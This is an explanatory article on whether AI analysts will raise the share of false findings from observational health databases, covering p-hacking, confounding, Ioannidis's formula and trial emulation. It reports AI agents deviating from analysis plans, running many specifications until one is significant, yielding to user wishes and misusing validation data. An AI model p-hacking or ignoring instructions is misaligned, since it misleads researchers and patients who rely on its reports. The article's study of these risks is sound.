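# Will AI research assistants multiply false findings from observational databases?

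## What is an observational database, and how does a false finding come out of one?

An observational database holds records, such as survey answers, doctor visits and prescriptions, about people whom no researcher assigned to a treatment. Epidemiologists, who study patterns of disease in populations, search these records for links between an exposure (a drug, a diet, the level of some substance in the blood) and an outcome such as a stroke or depression. A false finding is a reported link that does not exist, or runs in the opposite direction, in the population the claim is about. Planning, coding and writing up one of these analyses used to take a trained person weeks or longer. An AI analyst, a language-model system that writes and runs the analysis code and reports the result, can now do much of this work in hours.

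### The main kinds of database

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is one of the easiest observational databases to obtain. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, has run it continuously since 1999. According to CDC's *About NHANES*, about 5,000 randomly selected people take part each year. They answer questions about health, diet and income, have a physical examination and give samples for laboratory tests. Anyone may download the anonymised files. The data are released in two-year cycles, and the 2021–2023 release has more than 700 variables, according to *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025). Free software libraries can download the data automatically.

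UK Biobank is larger and less representative. Between 2006 and 2010 it recruited 503,317 volunteers aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of its 22 centres, and it has since added scans, genetic data and health records. Researchers must apply for access, and more than 22,000 now work with the data. Insurance claims are billing records with dated codes for diagnoses, procedures and dispensed drugs, often for millions of people. They contain little about anything that isn't billed, such as smoking. Hospital records cover fewer patients in more detail. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI analyst on a file of 118,255 clinic visits from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

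Reports of drug side effects are the weakest data of all. Doctors and patients in the United States send them voluntarily to the drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* says the agency does not require proof that the product caused the event. One report may list several drugs and several reactions without linking any drug to any reaction. Common drugs appear often simply because many people take them. The reports also can't be used to calculate how often a side effect occurs, because not every event is reported. The FDA used to process about 6 million reports a year across seven systems. On 11 March 2026, it moved the main drug file into a single new system, the Adverse Event Monitoring System.

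Researchers accept these problems because they often can't answer their question with a randomised trial, the better method. A trial assigns treatment at random, which makes the groups alike on average in everything else, whether or not anyone measured it. But trials are slow and expensive, and a harm that affects one patient in 50,000 is unlikely to show up in a trial of 3,000. It would also be unethical to assign people to smoke or live in poverty.

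### One study, from question to odds ratio

Suppose a researcher wonders whether adults with a high level of some blood marker are more often depressed. This example is invented, but real studies follow the same plan. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used NHANES to ask this question about a cholesterol ratio. Their paper, *Association between non-high-density lipoprotein cholesterol to high-density lipoprotein cholesterol ratio (NHHR)*, illustrates each choice such a study involves.

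Even the research question is a choice among many, since 700 variables make 244,650 possible pairs. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* (Mainous, 2025) describes groups that correlate a whole matrix of NHANES variables, pick out the significant pairs and only then devise a biological pathway to justify the study. Presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first is called HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known").

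Next the researcher decides whom to include. Yan and colleagues began with 70,190 participants and removed 30,440 who were under twenty. They then dropped 10,189 of the remaining 39,750 adults, about a quarter, because an answer or a measurement was missing. If depressed people skip the questionnaire or the blood test more often than others do, the adults who remain no longer represent the country. The file also lacks eligible people who never gave an interview. Between 1999 and 2014, 71% to 84% of eligible people gave one, depending on the cycle, according to CDC's *National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES)*.

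Researchers also choose which survey years to analyse. The seven cycles from 2005 to 2018 allow 28 unbroken runs of years, and chance variation in one cycle can make a result appear or disappear. Suchak and colleagues found that 10 of 14 papers on one inflammation index had used only part of the available data. Two of them tested whether the index was associated with diabetes, one using data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, though the survey had data for 1999–2020. Researchers may have a good reason to restrict the years, such as a change in laboratory method, but readers need to see it.

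The researcher must also turn measurements into categories. NHANES measures depression with nine questions, each scored 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more usually counts as depressed. The researcher could keep the marker as a continuous number or cut it into halves, thirds or quarters, and this choice changes the size of the reported association. Yan and colleagues found 5% higher odds of depression for each one-unit rise in their ratio, and 23% higher odds for people in the top quarter than for people in the bottom quarter. In the text, they mistakenly attach the 23% to each one-unit rise.

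In the invented study, the researcher ends up with 20,000 adults in four quarters of 5,000. In the top quarter 500 people are depressed, and in the bottom quarter 400. The odds of depression are therefore 500 to 4,500 in the top quarter and 400 to 4,600 in the bottom. Dividing the top quarter's odds by the bottom quarter's gives an odds ratio of 1.28, where 1 would mean no difference. The p-value is about 0.0005. Roughly, a p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no link and every other assumption behind the calculation held. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less, a threshold they are supposed to fix in advance.

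So far the result looks strong. But the researcher has yet to adjust for income.

| | Bottom quarter of the marker | Top quarter of the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer households | 160 of 1,000 depressed (16%) | 320 of 2,000 depressed (16%) |
| Other households | 240 of 4,000 depressed (6%) | 180 of 3,000 depressed (6%) |
| Everyone | 400 of 5,000 depressed (8%) | 500 of 5,000 depressed (10%) |

Within each income group, the marker makes no difference. The whole gap arises because poorer people have higher levels of it and are more often depressed. This is confounding, in which the compared groups differ in something besides the exposure under study that also affects the outcome. The pattern is realistic enough, since 54% of the depressed participants in Yan and colleagues' sample had low incomes, against 30% of the rest. Their odds ratio for the top quarter was 1.36 with no adjustment, 1.67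 after adjusting for age, sex and race, and 1.23 after adjusting for twelve more variables.

Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse. If the marker harms sleep and bad sleep leads to depression, adjusting for sleep hides a real effect. Yan and colleagues adjusted for total cholesterol, which is a component of the ratio they studied. With total cholesterol held fixed, the ratio can change only if HDL (the "good" cholesterol) changes, so the adjusted figure mostly reflects HDL.

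The last choice is what to report. Once adjusting for income has removed the finding, the researcher could stop or try other specifications (complete sets of analytic choices). With 28 ranges of survey years, three ways of cutting the marker, two definitions of depression and three sets of adjustments, there are 504 specifications, and splitting the sample by age or sex adds more. In adults over 60 surveyed between 2011 and 2016, the odds ratio for the top third compared with the bottom is 1.31, with a p-value of 0.03. The researcher publishes that result with an introduction explaining why the marker should matter in old age. This is p-hacking, which means trying several specifications and reporting those that reach significance. *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs* lists its usual forms, including dropping outliers, redefining a scale and reporting only some outcomes.

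### Chance, bias, selection and bugs

The invented researcher has met several different faults, and a cure for one of them does little for the others.

The p-value is meant to measure the role of chance in a finding, but people often misread a p-value of 0.03 as a 3% probability that the finding is false. The calculation assumes that there is no link, so it cannot also give the probability that this assumption is true, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found this misreading and others like it even among people with advanced statistical training.

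When no link exists and nothing else is wrong, about one test in twenty will still cross the significance threshold. A larger sample makes the chance errors smaller but does not change that rate. Across twenty independent tests of links that do not exist, the probability of at least one significant result is 64%. This is the problem of multiple testing. Yan and colleagues tested whether twelve characteristics altered their association and found two that did, body mass index and sleep disorders. If none of the twelve altered it and the tests were independent, two or more would come out significant about 12% of the time, so the two results are weak evidence by themselves.

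To account for multiple testing, statisticians often control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant. Suchak and colleagues did this for 28 NHANES papers, each of which had linked one variable to depression without correcting for multiple testing. They sorted the 28 p-values from smallest to largest and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which is stricter when there are more tests and allows for tests that overlap. A paper with a p-value of 0.002 remained significant, but two with 0.008 did not. Thirteen of the 28 results remained significant, and the other 15 are poorly supported but not necessarily false. The 28 tests include only published ones, and Suchak and colleagues concede that nobody can easily say how many hypotheses should be counted. Their list includes an earlier paper on the same cholesterol ratio and depression,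 which Yan and colleagues had missed, believing theirs was the only one.

This kind of correction does not reduce systematic error, which comes from confounding, from who ends up in the sample, or from bad measurement. If every number in the income table were ten times larger, the odds ratio would still be 1.28, but the p-value would be so small that the result would remain significant after any correction. Big databases therefore reduce chance error but can make a biased answer look very certain.

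Selective reporting is a different problem because it violates an assumption behind the p-value. Greenland and colleagues stress that the calculation is valid only if nobody used the intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. The 0.03 for adults over 60 was picked from hundreds of p-values, and a reader who sees only that number cannot know how it was chosen.

A coding mistake can produce a false finding even when the statistical method is sound. In the NHANES depression questionnaire, a refusal to answer is recorded as 7 and "don't know" as 9. An analyst who forgets to blank out those codes adds seven or nine points for each such answer to a score whose cut-off is ten, and so can classify people as depressed because they declined to answer. A result is reproducible if the same data and method give the same result, and this one is not, because someone who follows the published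 method with new code will get a different answer. Rerunning the original script will not expose the error, since the script repeats it. A reproducible result can also be misleading, as with the unadjusted 1.28, which anyone can reproduce exactly but which is still confounded.

A study can avoid all these faults and still support a false claim. The marker and depression may really be associated in the population, but depression may raise the marker, through poor eating or lack of exercise. NHANES measures both at about the same time, so it cannot show which came first. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but their abstract concludes that if the ratio rises in American adults, "their likelihood of developing depression also increases", which could be false even if the association is real.

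### What an AI analyst now does

The simplest AI analyst is a chatbot that suggests code for a person to run. A coding agent, as Brookings' *The train has left the station* explains, creates and edits its own files, runs them, finds errors and tries again, under heavy or light supervision. *Why can’t epidemiology be automated (yet)?* gave one such system two research questions and simulated data, and the system produced a plan, code, results and graphs. The output impressed the epidemiologists who set the test, but it contained errors, and the system failed outright with some underlying models.

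Wu and colleagues tested how much of the chain an AI agent could carry out. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026, the Moorfields data in three modes, from conversation to autonomous work, and with three levels of instruction. Given only the data, it proposed 18 research questions, a third of them about the same prominent yes-or-no variable. Given three outcomes to study, it wrote nine analysis plans, all with the right statistical framework, but made mistakes in carrying them out. In all six runs in the chat and code modes, it used a strict inequality at a cohort boundary and lost the same 184 cases out of 5,978. Given a detailed plan that excluded one variable from the main model, it repeatedly included that variable. The agent's text summaries mostly matched its logs, so reading the summaries alone would not have revealed either mistake.

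Other systems work inside hospitals. *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes software that starts from a topic, selects patients and drafts a manuscript, with a person refining the steps. Planning and ethics paperwork took 2 to 2.5 hours, modelling between 5 minutes and 10 hours, and the report 5 to 10 minutes. The software builds models that predict an outcome, which is easier than estimating what causes it. *NVAITC AI Scientist* (2026) reports an agent that drafted the queries defining patient groups for a genetic study of high blood pressure, reran the analysis as definitions changed and drafted the paper, with the team reviewing all of its work. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes agents, not specific to medicine, that also chose the question. All five runs produced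 a finished paper with no research input from a human.

An AI analyst can make every choice in the marker study: the pair of variables, the people, the years, the cut, the adjustments and the result that goes in the abstract. Agents now make many of these choices in code that the user may never read. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, warns that coding agents make it quick and easy to search through specifications while widening the range of these hidden choices. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same NHANES data and opposite instructions, and got opposite answers on vitamin D and depression, although each agent used defensible methods. An agent can run all 504 specifications in an afternoon, while the invented researcher would have needed weeks to work through them by hand. But as *Agentic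 genomics* notes of genetic studies, making analyses easier to run does not reduce the burden of multiple comparisons.

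## If analyses become cheap, must a larger share of findings be false?

Running more analyses of the same quality doesn't make a larger share of findings false, because true findings increase in the same proportion as false ones. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses on a health survey, and 200 are true. If the tests detect 80% of the true hypotheses and wrongly flag 5% of the false ones, the researchers report 160 true findings and 40 false ones, so 20% of their findings are false. If AI analysts then test 10,000 hypotheses of the same kind, false findings rise from 40 to 400, but true findings rise from 160 to 1,600, so the false share is still 20%.

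How much harm false findings do depends on who relies on them. A doctor who picks one paper from the larger pile still has a one-in-five chance of picking a false finding, but a panel writing a treatment guideline has to read everything on its topic, which is now ten times as much. Fa and Culjak worry mostly about readers like the panel. Limits on human time used to keep the volume of analyses roughly within what peer reviewers could handle, and AI agents remove those limits. But the extra true findings may do some good, so the number of false findings alone isn't enough to tell whether patients end up worse off.

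The share does change if cheap analysis alters which hypotheses people test, or how they test them.

### Ioannidis's formula

Most of this debate still uses the arithmetic of Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. He called R the ratio of real relationships to absent ones among those that a field tests, so odds of 1 to 4 mean that R is 0.25. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real relationship, and α is the significance threshold, usually 0.05. If researchers test c relationships, then on average they get:

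true findings = c × R × power / (R + 1)

false findings = c × α / (R + 1)

Dividing the true findings by the total gives the share that are true. Both c and R + 1 cancel:

share true = (R × power) / (R × power + α)

The amount of research, c, cancels out, so volume alone does not affect the share of findings that are true. With 80% power, a 5% threshold and odds of 1 to 4, the share is 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%. At odds of 1 to 20, it is 0.04 / 0.09, or 44%. The false discovery rate is one minus this share.

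Ioannidis then added bias. He defined u as the proportion of analyses that should have ended without a finding but that researchers report as findings anyway, because of faults in design, data, analysis or reporting. Chance errors don't count towards u, and he assumed that u is the same for real and absent relationships. A test misses some real relationships, and bias turns a fraction u of those misses into findings. Among absent relationships, a fraction α become findings by chance, and bias adds a fraction u of the remaining 1 − α. (The original paper left out a pair of parentheses in its table of these counts, which Ioannidis (2022), in *Correction*, restored.) Apart from the factors that cancel, the counts are now:

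true findings = R × (power + u × (1 − power))

false findings = α + u × (1 − α)

At odds of 1 to 4 with u = 0.2, true and false findings come to 0.21 and 0.24, so 47% of findings are true. Bias raises the number of true findings by 5% and multiplies the number of false ones by almost five. At odds of 1 to 20, the share that is true falls to 15%. The table gives the share of significant findings that are true at 80% power, and adds a much stricter threshold for comparison.

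| Threshold and bias | Odds of 1 to 4 | Odds of 1 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, no bias | 80% | 44% |
| 0.05, u = 0.2 | 47% | 15% |
| 0.001, no bias | over 99% | 98% |
| 0.001, u = 0.2 | 51% | 17% |

A stricter threshold removes nearly all errors due to chance but few of those due to bias. Ioannidis thought bias in observational research was large. For a well-powered exploratory study in epidemiology, he assumed odds of 1 to 10 and bias of u = 0.3, which makes 20% of positive findings true. For a well-powered randomised trial, he assumed even odds and u = 0.1, which makes 85% true. These inputs were his judgement of what was typical, and the claim in his paper's title depends on them.

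### How falling costs change the odds and the bias

When an analysis took weeks, the time required discouraged researchers from testing far-fetched ideas. A researcher who values a significant, publishable result as much as ten weeks of work would find a four-week analysis worthwhile only if the chance of significance is at least 40%. At 80% power, that means the hypothesis needs about a 47% chance of being true. If the analysis takes half a day, a 1% chance of significance is enough. Even a hypothesis that is certainly false has a 5% chance of producing a significant result, so the time required no longer screens out any hypothesis. This removes the reason to be selective for researchers who mainly need publications, though those who care whether their results are true will still choose carefully.

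Ioannidis imagined a study of 100,000 gene variants, of which about ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. If the study has 60% power and no bias, a result that just crosses the 5% threshold has about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being true. Arias-Castro (2016), in *Noisy Hypotheses in the Age of Discovery Science*, also assumed unbiased tests and showed that once hypotheses far outnumber the discoveries to be made, it becomes impossible to identify the true ones reliably.

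Making analyses quicker and easier can also raise u. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of an analyst who redefines an outcome after looking at preliminary results, which an AI analyst can do in seconds. Automated code can also introduce bias. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) warns that an AI might fit a statistical model using validation data that it should hold back for the final test. The resulting p-values would be too low, and correcting for multiple testing could not fix them.

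Other effects lower u. Ioannidis suggested that massive testing might yield so many significant results that researchers have enough to report and stop dredging for more. An AI analyst can also write a full protocol, follow it and report every specification it ran, which people often skip because it is tedious.

Whether AI raises the share of false findings may depend on which part of the work it speeds up most. In *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) modeled a researcher who wants the highest long-run return on time. The researcher first spends a fixed period discovering how valuable a project is, then drops it or develops it. Development includes chores that any paper needs, such as figures and formatting, and optional work, such as extra analyses to see whether the result holds up. If AI shortens the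 discovery period, the researcher becomes choosier about which projects to develop, because starting again takes less time. If AI shortens the chores, weaker projects become worth publishing. In both cases each paper gets less optional work, because the researcher's time is now worth more on other projects. In the model, papers become more thorough only if AI speeds up the optional work.

Duede and colleagues assumed that AI makes no additional mistakes, so these effects don't depend on AI errors. But their model defines a project's value as whatever the researcher gains from it, which need not be a true finding. Where journals reward significance, a more selective researcher may just be selecting for low p-values.

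Lower bias can exactly offset lower odds that a tested hypothesis is true. At odds of 1 to 4 and bias of u = 0.2, 47% of findings are true. If cheap analyses push the odds down to 1 to 10, but better design and full reporting cut u to 0.045, the share is still 47%. If the number of hypotheses also grows from 1,000 to 11,000, true findings rise from 168 to 809 and false ones from 192 to about 930. Once the odds fall below about 1 to 18, even removing all bias would not bring the share back to 47% unless researchers also adopted a stricter significance threshold.

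### Why 500 specifications are not 500 chances

Searching through specifications is one of the main sources of bias. Twenty independent tests of links that do not exist have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. An analyst who makes only five or six independent attempts at each hypothesis and reports any success has a false-positive rate of about 24%, the rate implied by assuming u = 0.2. An AI analyst could easily make that many attempts.

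But specifications aren't independent. In the invented study of a blood marker and depression, most of the 504 specifications used many of the same people and measurements, so when one came out near zero, most of the others did too. If every pair among 20 estimates has a correlation of 0.9, the chance of at least one significant result is about 16%, compared with 64% if the estimates were independent. That is still about three times the nominal 5%.

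The type of search also affects how wrong the published numbers are. Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, compared two types in a theoretical model in which journals prefer significant results. In "fast" p-hacking, each attempt is practically a fresh draw, as when a researcher discards a failed experiment and repeats it. In "slow" p-hacking, the researcher adjusts one analysis until it becomes significant, for example by moving a cut-off or dropping an outlier. Fast p-hacking always made the average published estimate more exaggerated. Slow p-hacking did the same when journals selected weakly for significance, but made the average less exaggerated when they selected strongly. A plausible reason is that adjusted results land just above the significance threshold, while results that reach it by luck often overshoot it.

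Cai and colleagues fitted their model to published studies of behavioural nudges and found that p-hacking may have reduced the exaggeration of effect sizes by as much as 54%. In studies of development aid and economic growth, it increased the exaggeration by 27%. They stress that their results concern the size of the estimates, and that p-hacking may still inflate the number of false positives. An AI analyst working on a large survey can do both types of p-hacking. It can slightly change a cut-off, or it can drop the marker and try another of the 700 variables, which is close to a fresh draw.

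### Why chance matters less in a large database

Drug studies often report a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly an outcome such as a stroke occurs in two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Statisticians usually work with its logarithm, which is then 0. Suppose a drug has no effect on strokes, but the people who take it are slightly sicker to begin with, and this confounding adds 0.1 to the log hazard ratio. The drug then appears to raise the risk of stroke by about 10%.

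Whether this error produces a significant result depends on the standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies by chance and shrinks as the number of strokes grows. With about 100 strokes in two groups of equal size, the standard error is around 0.2 and the biased result is significant 8% of the time, little more than the 5% expected by chance. With 1,600 strokes, the standard error is 0.05 and the result is significant about half the time. With 10,000 strokes, which a database of insurance claims can easily contain, the standard error is 0.02 and the result is almost always significant.

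If every comparison of unrelated things carried this bias at a standard error of 0.05, then at odds of 1 to 4 only a third of significant findings would be true, even if the tests never missed a real effect. Ioannidis's *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland* (2007) shows that as chance errors shrink towards zero, the share of true findings can't exceed R / (R + u), so most findings can be true only if u is smaller than R. With R at 1 to 20 and u at 0.2, the ceiling is 20%, however large the database. The share of true findings therefore depends heavily on the size of systematic error, which researchers can measure by testing drugs on outcomes they are known not to affect.

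Running more studies does not remove a shared error either. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) includes a simulation in which AI produces more studies but makes them more alike. The extra studies average out random noise, but their shared error grows. Net knowledge peaks at an intermediate level of AI use, which is lower in mature fields, where extra studies add little. This result illustrates a possibility and depends on the assumption that AI makes studies more alike.

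### Objections to the formula

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but they rejected Ioannidis's proof that most published findings are false. They objected that his calculation uses only whether a result is significant, so a p-value of 0.001 counts for no more than one of 0.049, and that even his smallest bias term, 10%, drastically weakens the evidence from any study. They also considered the argument circular, because the only designs that ended up with at least a 50% chance of being right were the ones to which Ioannidis had given at least a 50% chance at the start.

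Ioannidis replied that anyone can put a smaller α into the equations, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. The complaint about p-values is right when bias is absent. At odds of 1 to 20, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the share of true findings from 44% to 98%. With bias of u = 0.2, the same change raises it only from 15% to 17%. The dispute therefore depends on the size of u, which neither side had measured directly.

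They also disagreed about popular topics, a dispute that bears directly on cheap analysis. Ioannidis claimed that the more teams work on a question, the less likely its findings are to be true. Goodman and Greenland answered that more studies raise the number of false claims but not their proportion. Which claim is right depends on what readers see. If ten independent teams each test the 1,000 hypotheses from the start of this discussion, without bias, they obtain 1,600 true positives and 400 false ones, so 80% of the significant results are true, as before. But if readers learn only that at least one team found a significant result for a hypothesis, they will hear this about nearly all of the 200 true hypotheses and roughly 321 of the 800 false ones, so only 38% of the hypotheses they hear about are true.

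Readers who see all ten results can easily tell true hypotheses from false ones, because a true hypothesis averages eight significant results and a false one averages 0.5. Ioannidis made a similar point in his reply, writing that many teams lead to genuine progress when all their results are available. Ten AI analysts could replace the ten teams only if they worked on different data, because analyses of the same database are subject to the same chance patterns and confounding.

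Another criticism, from the statistician Andrew Gelman, is that findings shouldn't be classified as true or false at all. *Let’s stop talking about published research findings being true or false* (Gelman, 2017) argues that effects are hardly ever exactly zero, and that papers seldom make claims precise enough to be simply true or false. Gelman would rather ask how often estimates have the wrong sign or are too large. The biostatistician Jeff Leek had answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Why I disagree with Andrew Gelman’s critique of my paper* (2013), which noted that if no effect is ever zero, then all published research is true by Ioannidis's standards.

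Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, tested how much this matters by simulating literatures of 5,000 findings. They let effects vary continuously and counted an effect as real only if it exceeded a minimum size of interest. For well-powered exploratory epidemiology, 17% to 20% of findings were true, depending on how the effects varied, compared with 20% from the formula. The formula's low estimate therefore comes from the assumed odds and bias, not from treating effects as all or nothing. Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, pointed out that nobody knows the odds in advance.

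### Estimating the share from published p-values

Jager and Leek (2013), in *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true*, tried to estimate the share of false findings without assuming the odds that a tested relationship exists. When no relationship exists, p-values below 0.05 are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. When one does exist, they cluster near zero. Jager and Leek collected 5,322 p-values from the abstracts of 77,430 papers published in five leading journals between 2000 and 2010, and fitted a mixture of the two patterns to them. They estimated that 14% of the reported results were false positives. The estimate was 11% for the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, which publishes far more observational research than the other four. The overall rate did not rise significantly as submissions to the journals grew.

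Several statisticians replied that the p-values in abstracts are a selected sample, as *Sensitivity Analysis for False Discovery Rate Estimation with Published p-Values* (Cao, Yi and Habiger, 2026) recounts. Two of them, Benjamini and Hechtlinger, found that including p-values of exactly 0.05 raised the estimated false discovery rate from 14% to 20%. Cao and colleagues reanalysed the p-values from one of the journals, *The Lancet*. The estimate was about 19% if journals are equally likely to publish any p-value below 0.05, but about 30% if journals are two and a half times as likely to publish one below 0.025 as one between 0.025 and 0.05.

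Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, met several of the objections by using only clinical trials and one p-value from each abstract. They estimated that the highest false-positive share that fits the data is 13%, with a range of 8% to 21%. So it seems fairly safe to say that most significant results from trials in the best journals are not due to chance. That may not hold for the journals that publish mass-produced papers. *High-throughput analysis suggests differences in journal false discovery rate by subject area*, which covers more than 30,000 abstracts in 94 journals, found higher estimated rates in journals with lower impact factors, meaning their papers are cited less. Leek, summing up the exchange in *Is most science false?* (2013), thought it unlikely that most published research is false but expected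 the answer to vary with the definition, the journal and the field.

These estimates have a more basic weakness for observational databases. Confounding produces small p-values just as a real effect does, so the method counts a confounded association as a true positive. The 11% for the epidemiology journal is at best an estimate of the share of findings that are false because of chance. Systematic error could make a much larger share false.

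### Cheaper analysis also makes checking cheaper

Fa and Culjak, who warn about a flood of plausible results, also make the best case against pessimism. An agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can try to refute it just as easily, so authors lose their excuse for not trying. Jessica Hullman's *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis* (2024) had raised a related hope that AI assistants might keep track of assumptions and of the many analyses an analyst could have run, which people find hard to hold in mind. In Duede and colleagues' model, this corresponds to speeding up the optional work, the one change that makes papers more thorough.

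Checking a finding achieves less when the check repeats the original error. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, showed that replication raises the share of findings that are true. At odds of 1 to 20 and with no bias, requiring a second significant result from another database raises that share from 44% to 93%. With u = 0.2, it raises the share from 15% to 38% if bias affects the two studies independently. If the same bias affects both, for example because neither database records income, the share stays at 15%, because false results caused by bias in the first study recur in the second.

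This limits what an AI checker can do with the data that produced the finding. It can catch a coding mistake or a result that vanishes when the survey years change, but it can't supply the missing income variable, and getting better data costs about as much as it did before. That may be why *Statistics in the Age of AI* predicts that the cost of producing analyses will fall faster than the cost of validating them. Researchers also don't have to publish failed checks, and they could use the same software to find the one specification that survives. Experiments are needed to show whether automated checks catch errors in practice.

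### What the data would have to supply

Judging whether AI analysts are raising the share of false findings requires knowing the odds that the hypotheses they test are true, compared with the odds for hypotheses people chose when analysis was slow. Randomised trials of the same questions give some idea of how often database findings hold up. One would also need to know the typical size of systematic error relative to the standard error, because in large databases this largely sets the maximum share of false findings. To assess the effect of searching, one would need to know how many specifications AI analysts try before reporting one, how strongly the results correlate, and how much a user's wishes influence which result they report.

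Knowing how many analyses went unpublished would also help. Schimmack and Bartoš use an old result to calculate the maximum share of significant results that are false positives from the share of all tests that are significant. If 30% of the tests researchers run are significant, at most 12% of the significant results can be false positives. If only 10% are significant, the limit is 47%. The share of tests that are significant is very hard to establish for human researchers, because few record everything they try. An AI analyst can log every test it runs, so this share could be calculated if users kept and published the logs.

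## How often do careful database studies match randomised trials?

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston used insurance claims to copy 32 randomised drug trials. Depending on how they measured agreement, 66% to 75% of the database results matched the trial. Agreement was much closer for trials that claims data could copy well. Experts planned these studies with unusual care, so the results are probably near the best that database research can do.

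### Copying a trial, element by element

The Boston team used target trial emulation, an approach the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins described in 2016. Researchers write the protocol of a randomised trial that would answer their question, then follow it as closely as existing records allow. The trial can be hypothetical, but if it has been run, researchers can check their answer against its result.

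One of the 32 trials, ARISTOTLE, compared the newer blood thinner apixaban with warfarin in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The table compares the trial with the database version that Wang and Schneeweiss (2023) report in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*.

| Element | In the trial | In the insurance claims |
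|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Volunteers with atrial fibrillation who met the entry criteria | Patients whose records met the same criteria, as far as the codes allowed |
| Treatments | Apixaban or warfarin | A first prescription for either drug |
| Assignment | Random | The doctor's choice, followed by matching on more than 100 recorded characteristics |
| Start of follow-up | Randomisation | The first time the patient collected the drug |
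| Outcome | Stroke or a clot elsewhere, confirmed by a committee | Diagnosis codes for the same events |
| Analysis | Everyone, in the group chance assigned them to | Mainly the time patients stayed on the drug, because people stop sooner in everyday care |

The researchers matched patients by propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with a given recorded history would get one drug rather than the other. Pairing patients with nearly equal scores makes the groups similar in the characteristics recorded in the claims data, but not necessarily in others.

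In the trial, people on apixaban had strokes or clots at a 21% lower rate (hazard ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.95). In the database study, the rate was 32% lower (hazard ratio 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.76). The confidence intervals show the range of effects reasonably compatible with each set of data. Both studies favoured apixaban, but the database study estimated a larger benefit. Its patients were six years older on average and more often women, so the real effect may have differed between the two groups.

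Many database studies go wrong at the start of follow-up. In a trial, a patient becomes eligible, gets a treatment and enters follow-up at the same moment, and *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* advises aligning these three events in database studies that emulate trials. Suppose researchers instead follow 2,000 people from diagnosis and count anyone who ever takes a certain drug, which has no effect, as treated. Half the people plan to start the drug after six months, and in each half 100 people die in the first six months and 100 in the next six. The 100 who die before their planned first dose are counted as untreated. The treated group then has 100 deaths among 900 people (11%) and the untreated group has 300 among 1,100 (27%), so the drug seems to cut the risk of death by more than half.

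Immortal time bias occurs when, for example, people must survive six months to count as treated, so nobody in the treated group can die during that time. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found this bias in 57% of observational studies. It also describes a Swedish study that emulated IDEAL, a trial of when to start dialysis. The emulation gave hazard ratios for death of 0.96 to 0.97, consistent with the trial, but conventional analyses that introduced this kind of error reversed the association.

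Starting from the first prescription also prevents a related error called depletion of susceptibles. If a study includes people who have taken a drug for years, those it harmed early have already stopped taking it or died, so the drug looks safer than it is. But emulation doesn't correct for confounders that the data don't record.

Readers can judge an emulation only if they know how each element of the trial protocol was mapped onto the data. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *VirtualTrialHarness* that transparent reporting requires authors to specify this. Wang and Tang's team report that only 58% of the 200 emulations in a 2023 review described their protocol in full. The TARGET statement, a reporting guideline published in 2025, addresses this problem.

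### How the Boston project worked

The project is called RCT-DUPLICATE (RCT stands for randomised controlled trial). Its main funder was the FDA, which wanted to know when database studies could inform its decisions. Wang and Schneeweiss's team chose trials that they had a fair chance of copying. The insurance claims had to record the treatments, outcome, main entry criteria and most important confounders, and cover enough patients to give the database study at least as much statistical power as the trial. Of the 32 trials, 30 had finished and two were still running. Most tested drugs for diabetes, blood clots, heart disease or lung disease. Thirteen aimed to show that a drug was better than the alternative, and 19 were non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a drug isn't meaningfully worse.

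The team posted every protocol on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov before comparing outcomes between treatments. Until then, they looked only at things like patient numbers and the balance between the groups. They also checked 35 outcomes whose relation to the drugs was already known, and got the expected result for 83%.

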